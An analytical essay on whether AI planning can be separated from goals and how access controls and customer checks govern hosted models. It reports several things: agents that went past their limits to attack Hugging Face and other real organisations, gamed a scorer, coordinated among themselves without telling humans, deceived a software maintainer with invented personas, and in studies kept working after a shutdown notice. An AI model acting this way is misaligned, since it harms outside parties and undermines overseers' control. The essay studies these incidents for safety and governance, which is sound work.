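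Shah thought a plan-only system still added a useful margin of safety. To cause extinction, a plan would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it led, and he thought AI might do a great deal of useful work before it could produce such a plan. He first took Yudkowsky to mean that any plan powerful enough to build molecular machines was dangerous whatever its source, which he thought obviously false if the planner was well motivated. Shah later concluded that Yudkowsky was making a narrower claim, that reading the plan adds no safety because a superintelligence with bad goals would have picked one that convinced its readers.

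The narrower claim depends on the planner having goals of its own. If separability holds, the planner has no aim to hide from the reader, so the worst version of the checking problem disappears. But plans can still be too long to follow, and training on approval can still make bad plans look good.

### When someone connects the planner to the world

In the second of the September conversations, Soares raised an objection he expected readers to have, that a planner describes what would work while a dangerous agent does it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the agent. A shell command is a typed instruction that runs a program. Here the program would send the planner a goal and a description of the current situation, carry out the first step of the plan it returned, add the result to the description, and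 ask for a new plan.

This is *re-coupling*, in which someone reconnects planning to action after a developer has separated them. It doesn't require any change to the model. If the water company had given such a program authority to buy things, it could have ordered the twelve sets of pipes before anyone had read the plan.

The connected system may still have no lasting motive. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a model that helps a user be on time for a meeting next Thursday by setting reminders and booking the appointment for a sensible hour, and on another occasion investigates a scientific question. It works flexibly towards a goal both times, but each goal comes from the prompt, and it pursues no single outcome on every occasion. In reply to Yudkowsky, the essay makes Karnofsky's point that a utility function fitted to a system's behaviour need not be what drives it. This is good support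 for the view that separability can survive use as an agent, at least for a while, but an agent with no lasting motive can still carry out a badly specified plan.

Re-coupling can also happen inside the planner, when someone trains it further on outcomes. A trading firm, for example, might reward it each month according to the profit its plans earned. In Yudkowsky's description of a cat learning to hunt, each missed mouse causes small adjustments throughout the brain, until many parts that do no search of their own push towards catching mice. Training on profit might similarly spread a tendency to pursue profit through the planner, without leaving any one component that an inspector could identify as the goal.

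Ngo's theory supports the same conclusion. If a model lacks persistence and long-term memory because its training never rewarded them, a firm that starts to reward them will probably get them. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues, somewhat reassuringly, that training should push against a preference that lasts across tasks, because it would compete with whatever earns reward on the current task. That seems plausible for a model trained on thousands of unrelated tasks, but less so for the trading firm's model, because all its tasks reward the same outcome.

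### Narrow tasks and plans that stay open to correction

These harms are more likely in some uses than others, and Shah gave examples of jobs he thought a limited system could do safely. It might label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. It might also search for inputs that make another system misbehave, so that developers could train on them. People could test much of this work, and none of it seemed to him to need a very general planner.

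Yudkowsky doubted that such help would be enough. He said better tools for looking inside a model might give stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, but no way to make it stop. Shah answered that training on the bad inputs was a way to change the system. They disagreed here mostly about whether modest tools would prevent a catastrophe, and much less about whether the tools themselves were dangerous.

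Ngo made a related point in the comments on Raemon's post. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and observed that the argument's structure stays the same. It plainly fails for chess, so its supporters need to explain where it starts to work. One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem, is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the world at every step. Ngo asked why the threshold should be that level of difficulty rather than half or ten times it, and another commenter conceded that nobody knows exactly where it is. The water company's task is easy by comparison, which suggests that poor specification can cause local harm well below any threshold for catastrophe.

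A more ambitious proposal is to give a planner goals about its plans instead of goals about the world. It might aim to produce plans that people can still correct or stop once they are under way. Shah asked why such a system should be impossible, given that the danger seemed to require a badly motivated planner. Soares replied that if he had a powerful optimiser that only produced correctable plans for a given goal, he would consider the problem mostly solved. He thought the difficulty was getting the optimiser to aim at producing such plans.

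Both sides accept that a safe planner is possible but disagree about how hard it is to make. Shah thought several routes were neither clearly safe nor clearly doomed, and he was puzzled by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were of disaster. Yudkowsky compared the task to rocketry, where the forces are so large that a rocket explodes unless engineers constrain every part. The exchange doesn't settle who is right. On either view, though, the remaining work is to shape what the planner aims at, and restricting who can use it doesn't do that.

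### What access rules could reduce

Access rules do least to prevent mistakes in specifying objectives. A developer could reserve powerful planning for organisations with trained staff, who might state their goals more carefully. But the water manager, who made such a mistake, would probably qualify for access.

Access controls could help somewhat with checking plans. A developer might release detailed biological or engineering plans only to customers with the expertise to review them, or require a second reviewer before anyone acts. This is useful when experts can understand a plan that ordinary users can't, but no customer is qualified to review a plan that nobody can understand.

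Ngo saw another use for such rules. A draft summary of his views suggested that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo, who later rejected the distinction between misuse and misalignment, disowned that claim and said plenty of people would be willing to use narrow systems in ways that could destroy the world. If he is right, even a planner that was safe in every other respect would need rules to stop some people from using it destructively.

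Access rules are most useful against re-coupling. A developer that hosts its model can refuse to connect it to outside tools and can forbid customers to train it further. Customers could still write their own loop around the model's text answers, so the developer would also have to watch for this. Once someone else has the weights, the developer cannot prevent the loop or the training. Developers themselves also have the means and a commercial reason to re-couple a planner, often before any customer has used it.

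## What tests and incidents show about planning and motivation

Developers now run language models in loops like the one Yudkowsky described, sometimes for days, so researchers can observe what a strong planner does once it has tools. Separability is supported if the model plans well when asked and pursues nothing else, and undermined if it pursues outcomes nobody requested, particularly if this happens more as models become more capable or as developers train them harder on results.

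An unrequested action isn't by itself evidence of motivation. The model might be following a badly worded instruction, or playing a part because the test reads like a story about a rebellious machine. The test might also be faulty, with no legitimate way to finish. Outcome-seeking motivation is a lasting disposition, so it should appear across very different tasks, but most experiments end after one task.

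### How fully models use their abilities

Everitt and colleagues sought to measure goal-directedness separately from ability by having eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build towers out of three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks with a measuring tool that gave a slightly different reading each time. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it had to carry out such a plan while the program changed about a fifth of its actions at random and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia.

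The score is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get by using its abilities fully. To take invented figures, suppose random choice gives a tower of 15 cm and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

Most models fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements before building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest and may not have fallen short at all. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

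So in spring 2025 a model could have an ability without fully using it, which fits the view that ability and drive are separate. But because the experimenters assigned the goals, the study can't show whether models have goals of their own. It also had to leave out models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, because they kept making up the program's replies. The study therefore didn't cover the kind of training that most worries critics of separability.

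*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from a similar concern, that an agent may fail at a goal because it lacks the skill rather than the goal. The experimenters first tested the agent's skills. They then changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and gave it tasks with intermediate goals. The agent handled both, but its behaviour shifted when they added irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

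That sensitivity affects how to interpret other tests. An agent that pursues something nobody mentioned may be reacting to an object in its environment that looks like a target, and would ignore it elsewhere. The experimenters also probed the agent's internal activations for information about its goal, before and after it reasoned. Such probes could eventually help with cases like the wandering mouse, whose behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether it is after the cheese.

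### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

An agent that avoids being switched off would be a more direct sign of instrumental convergence. Schlatter and colleagues built a test for this, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes and reassesses. Models answered a series of questions and ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

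They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to remove. The reassessment distinguishes this from the much larger claims that leading future systems will probably resist shutdown unless developers intervene substantially, and that they will do so even when resisting leads to an existential catastrophe. It also notes that most results from twelve of the models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

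Task completion could explain the positive results too. The model still has questions to answer when it is told that it is about to be shut down, and getting around the shutdown script lets it finish them. A cleaner test would shut the model down after it had answered every question. If it still interfered with the script, unfinished work could not be the reason.

### Whether failures follow a consistent aim

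If capable models picked up goals of their own, one might expect their failures to point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a model answers the same multiple-choice question thirty times and picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias. If its answers vary, part of the error is variance. The researchers use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

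The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. For most tasks, they took at least thirty samples per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Long attempts were also less consistent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 responded differently to a question about its own disconnection on almost every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference about survival.

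The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

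Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a model can get better at planning without acquiring a stable aim. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can't support this inference. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost entirely incoherent, but it might still coherently pursue goals contrary to its users' interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent.

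The objection is strong. Error-incoherence describes how a model's mistakes vary, and a multiple-choice question gives a model little opportunity to pursue any other goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with clear right answers and that studying hidden goals requires other methods. They also expect a different result where the training objective is wrong. Greater capability would then reduce the other errors but not the gap between what developers rewarded and what they intended, so failures would become more consistent. The study is decent evidence about random failure on well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence about systems whose developers rewarded the wrong thing.

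The researchers also found that when they averaged several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. They thought averaging was impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't go back and try again. But agents that check one another's work might achieve a similar reduction.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It told each agent to break into a practice target, using only one specified flaw, and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another or the internet.

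Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had authorised the messages or the attack. OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

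Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The agents could already produce correct flags, but they believed this scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had. An earlier explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in late July, was that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions they could copy to pass.

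The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. These agents had all joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records from private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
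| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents did not attack because they thought the exercise called for it. The investigators found frequent remarks that the attack was out of scope, and no case in which an agent concluded that OpenAI intended it. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It may well have been right that its task was impossible. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym targets can't be broken through the specified flaw, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

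Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But no agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

Agents near the end of their computing budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances but would teach other agents something. One agent ended its run early, with a very large budget left, after others urged it to. It had little to lose, because it had already seen a flag in a way it thought would disqualify it. An agent with better prospects called off a similar experiment because the risk to its own task was too high. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why some took these risks.

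The figures make these findings look more certain than they are. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully. The other 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not question or test.

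They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training. CyberScoop, citing OpenAI's technical report, wrote that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes work on reinforcement learning, but planning to change training doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

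### Three organisations breached during Claude's tests

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to attack a fictional target. It told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

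Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised the system as real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then argued itself back into believing that everything was simulated, partly because the clock said 2026.
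- An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is plausible for Mythos 5, whose prompt contained false information. Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic is also judging its own product, although it was discussing an outside review with METR.

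Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how willing the models were to attack real systems, because most runs may never have led them to one. Anthropic also warns against reading the newest model's restraint as a trend, since nobody designed the three incidents as a comparison.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not authorised them to act against real people or organisations, but it also hadn't told them not to deceive anyone, because it hadn't thought it necessary.

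Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, so these differences don't establish that the tendency grows with capability. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

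AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence in trying to complete their assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so some of the recorded behaviour may have been role-play.

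### Over-pursued tasks or a wish to pass

All three incidents can be read as cases of agents pursuing an assigned task too hard. Each began with a difficult exercise, and none of the reports describes an idle agent setting out to acquire anything. Wijk and colleagues found that activity around Hugging Face fell off partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. An agent that valued access or power for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest. (Many of the leading agents also stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down, so the decline is weaker evidence than it looks.)

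OpenAI's agents, however, were pursuing a passing score rather than the assigned task. OpenAI had asked them to capture a flag by exploiting one particular flaw. When that was impossible, an agent devoted to the task as stated would have reported that it couldn't be done. These agents instead tried to get a passing score by other means, which nobody had requested. Hundreds of agents working on different exercises had the same aim.

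A general disposition to get a pass, whatever the exercise, would be a narrow kind of outcome-seeking motivation. It would be easy for training to produce, because a preference for passing earns reward on every task. For the same reason, the argument in *Two Tales of AI Takeover* that training works against lasting preferences doesn't apply to it. This disposition is inferred from the pattern of behaviour, which might instead come from a learned habit of cooperation, or from agents treating one another's requests as instructions.

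Running the same models under other conditions would help separate these explanations. Developers could give some agents solvable exercises, and others impossible ones with an approved way to report the problem. A third group could have the same access but no task. Over-pursuit would be the better explanation if the break-ins stopped once agents could report the problem, but not if the idle agents still gathered login details. AISI's runs with adequate instructions are a small part of such an experiment, and they suggest that solvable tasks alone would not remove the behaviour.

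The Hugging Face attack also makes the findings of Hägele and colleagues less reassuring. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during one stretch of the attack joined in. Hägele and colleagues would class an error that nearly every agent makes as bias, not variance, although agents that read the same messages are hardly independent samples. Agents also reproduced important findings before hundreds of other agents acted on them. Such checking may keep a long joint effort on course even when each agent would drift if it worked alone.

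### The forms of separability that remain

None of this bears much on whether a strong planner without outcome-seeking motivation is possible in principle. The claim that ordinary training produces such planners has modest support. Many models did not use all their abilities, most of the results from twelve models in the shutdown test suggested that resistance was not widespread, and no incident revealed a fixed aim unrelated to the exercise. But most of the tests were short, and a general drive to pass would look like diligence in nearly all of them. The most useful test of the claim would compare models that differ only in how much outcome-based training they received, and none of these studies does that.

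The evidence is strongest against separability in models used as agents. These agents may still have been separable by the strict definition, if their aims came entirely from their exercises. But the case for access governance also depends on a planner without aims of its own serving whoever directs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were directing these agents to measure their skill, and the agents attacked outsiders.

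It is unknown how often this would happen in ordinary use. All three organisations had removed or reduced the usual safeguards, and hacking exercises reward the same persistence that led to this behaviour. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, OpenAI makes a similar claim about detecting it, and AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. None of the three cases involved a customer whom the organisation could have checked.

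## Customer checks and tiered access to hosted models

A *hosted model* runs on servers its developer controls or contracts, and customers reach it only through a service. The developer can so ask customers who they are, watch what they request and cut them off, as Anthropic did with the hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025. *Know-your-customer (KYC) rules* require companies to establish who a customer is and what they intend, before or while serving them. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and AI developers now run similar checks, mostly voluntarily.

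To check whether a customer works for a security firm, as those hackers claimed to, a provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, which might come from the company's registration number or a call to its head office.

### Developers and computing providers

A model's developer can check who uses the finished model, and a computing provider, which rents out servers, can check who uses them to train or run their own models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require computing providers to check their customers. The government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it over time, so that the scheme covers developers of the most advanced models but not other customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also need staff able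 to run the scheme, and agreements with other countries so that customers couldn't avoid the checks by renting servers abroad.

Work on some of these checks was already under way in the United States. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the rules began with a January 2021 order in which President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreigners who open accounts. President Biden's October 2023 order extended this to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

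In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for cloud companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, they would have to keep a list of their foreign users' names, addresses and financial information, and certify their compliance every year. They would also have to disclose any transaction that could help a foreign user train a large model with potentially malicious capabilities. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

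Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about the hackers who used Claude, because they were using a model Anthropic had already trained. Computing providers matter more when people build their own models or run downloaded ones on rented servers. With a hosted model, the developer deals with the customer.

### How a request passes through the checks

Suppose an engineer at a port reads about a newly published software flaw and wants to know whether it leaves the port's cargo-booking site open to attack. The surest way to find out is to write a working attack and try it on a copy of the site. A criminal attacking the site would write much the same code.

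The engineer may first have to prove her identity. OpenAI introduced checks on organisations in April 2025. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that access to some future models would require a government-issued identity document. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations would not be eligible. Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, which applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

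According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may check a customer's identity when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks, so most users may never be asked. It asks for an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

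To get fewer restrictions on security work, the engineer would apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. OpenAI may ask about the port's security staff, the defensive work they plan and the account they will use. It considers the applicant's identity, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

If OpenAI approves the application, it assigns the port to an access tier. The extra access takes effect only when an administrator at the port switches it on for particular staff or projects.

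| Tier | Who can have it | Intended work | GPT-6 Astra's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Reviewing and patching code, planning defences | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals can't apply | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, controlled vulnerability research | Fewer refusals |

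A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires Red and a further approval. OpenAI also verifies the customer's security arrangements and accepts requests only from an agreed list of network addresses.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how access tiers changed the models' responses in an earlier version of the programme. A user asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the attack and a test server. It then declined to run the attack against a live web address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive tier, set up the live attack and tried it on a test server. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so each approval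 mostly gave the customer more permission.

Providers continue to check customers after approving them. Anthropic and OpenAI both use *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for and block harmful requests and answers. OpenAI also makes its models more cautious for accounts it considers higher risk, and it now uses more context when monitoring those accounts, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That is a sensible response to attackers who split an operation into small, innocent-looking tasks, as the 2025 hackers did.

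**Suspension and reporting.** Anthropic may still ban a verified customer, for instance after repeated violations, and the customer can appeal. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to notify the US government when it finds significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports before publishing them. The notification promise is voluntary and concerns patterns, whereas a US bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000 with the customer's name.

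This process is weakest at confirming that the port's engineer is authorised to attack the system she names. OpenAI's rules allow tests only on systems the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, but a passport doesn't show who owns a website. OpenAI said that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

### Why most flags are wrong

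Malicious customers are rare, so even an accurate check will usually be wrong when it flags someone. Take an illustrative developer with 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious. Its check catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If *p* is the malicious share of the accounts, *s* the share of malicious accounts it catches and *f* the share of honest accounts it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

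*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The next table compares this with the same check applied only to 10,000 people who apply for a dangerous capability, 50 of them malicious.

| | All accounts | Applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious | 100 | 50 |
| Malicious and flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Honest but flagged | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 31% |
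| Malicious and missed | 10 | 5 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but its flags are more often correct among the applicants because 0.5% of them are malicious, compared with 0.01% in the other group. If each flag takes an hour to review, reviewing them all takes about five years of full-time work in the first case and less than four weeks in the second.

The main case for tiers is that a developer can keep a standard model open for ordinary uses, with light customer checks and the dangerous capability blocked, and closely scrutinize only the people who ask to have it unblocked. This depends on the block holding, because a criminal who can trick the standard model into helping has no reason to apply for further access.

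The response to a flag should also depend on how often flags are right. Banning every flagged account in the first column would shut out 111 honest customers for each malicious one. Anthropic chose a much milder response for Fable 5, the version of its most capable model released to the public in June 2026. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly a third of flags on applicants are right, so calling a flagged applicant's employer is easy to justify.

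Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This catches more harmful requests but also hinders people doing legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that August.

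The check in the first column is still useful even though few of its flags are correct, because it finds 90 of the 100 malicious accounts. If the passport requirement deterred most criminals from applying, an even smaller share of flags would be correct, although the system would be working better.

The five malicious applicants the check misses are a more serious problem, because approval gives them a less restricted model than they had before. Missing them may be tolerable if the risk is fraud. But if one user could do catastrophic damage, catching 90% of malicious applicants is not enough, and a developer would have reason to limit the capability to a few organisations it knows well.

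### Who gets the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), only about 40 organisations were getting access. That month OpenAI made its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, available to a wider group. It added tiers to a programme that already verified individuals automatically, and offered the model to customers who passed the highest level of verification.

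A company that limits access to 40 organisations can get to know each one, which makes a false identity much less likely to work. But such a list is more likely to include large technology firms and security vendors than a port, which also has systems to protect. OpenAI can reach many more defenders but has to rely more on documents and automatic checks.

OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's later list of tiers, Blue alone does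 not reduce Astra's refusals, so access has widened less than the announcement suggested.

Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge how well it chose. Fortune also reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore loses money when it judges an applicant untrustworthy. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase doesn't guarantee access, which is a reasonable safeguard, but no outside body appears to check how the company applies those rules.

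### The order against foreign users

In June 2026 the US government imposed its own customer check with almost no notice. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

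Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' work, says this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. (The article also calls the model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April Mythos 5. That was Mythos Preview.)

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method did not give the public the full abilities of Mythos 5. If it had, a fast and very broad order would have been easy to defend. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government allowed the model back.

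Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

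The order was poorly suited to the problem that prompted it. The technique would have worked equally well for an American criminal, and nationality is a weak predictor of whether someone intends harm. A better classifier fixed the problem without depending on who the customer was. The ban also cut off foreign businesses with no connection to any misuse. Legion, a legal technology company, has sued over its Canadian teams' loss of access, according to the Mondaq article.

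The episode is a reason to build customer checks before they are needed. A developer that already knew which organisations its customers belonged to could have obeyed a narrow order without shutting out everyone else, and the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were a limited set of vetted organisations. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. Collecting this data would make a similar order easier to obey and perhaps easier to issue.

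### How malicious customers get through

Identity checks can fail at a basic level. Britain's financial regulator fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million in 2025. In *Know your customer without asking too much*, Halkina, who works in the identity-checking industry, recalls that people had opened Monzo accounts with Buckingham Palace as their home address. Halkina recommends reading the chip in a passport and confirming that a live person is in front of the camera. These steps make a stolen document harder to use, but they don't prevent a real person from passing the check and then letting somebody else use the account.

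OpenAI allows each identity document to verify only one organisation every 90 days. One willing person could still register about four organisations a year, but a criminal who wanted hundreds of accounts would have to recruit many people. The limit therefore hinders large-scale misuse much more than it hinders a single determined attacker, who may be the greater worry for catastrophic harm.

When a verified company passes on requests from its own customers, the developer has checked the company but knows almost nothing about the people behind the requests. OpenAI therefore forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. The proposed US cloud rule would have addressed the same problem by requiring foreign resellers to run their own identity checks. A ban on resale also needs enforcement, since a dishonest reseller can present its customers' requests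 as its own.

Some users will turn malicious after being verified, and others will have their accounts stolen. Since June 2026 OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. Administrators can limit access to the staff who need it. These measures help against thieves and careless colleagues, but much less against a trusted employee with a grievance.

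Banks respond to changing risk by rechecking customers. A European Union regulation that applies from July 2027 will require them to update information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on others at least every five years. A hosted-model customer's intentions could change within hours, so yearly checks could only supplement monitoring of what the customer does.

### Privacy, speech and the missing evidence

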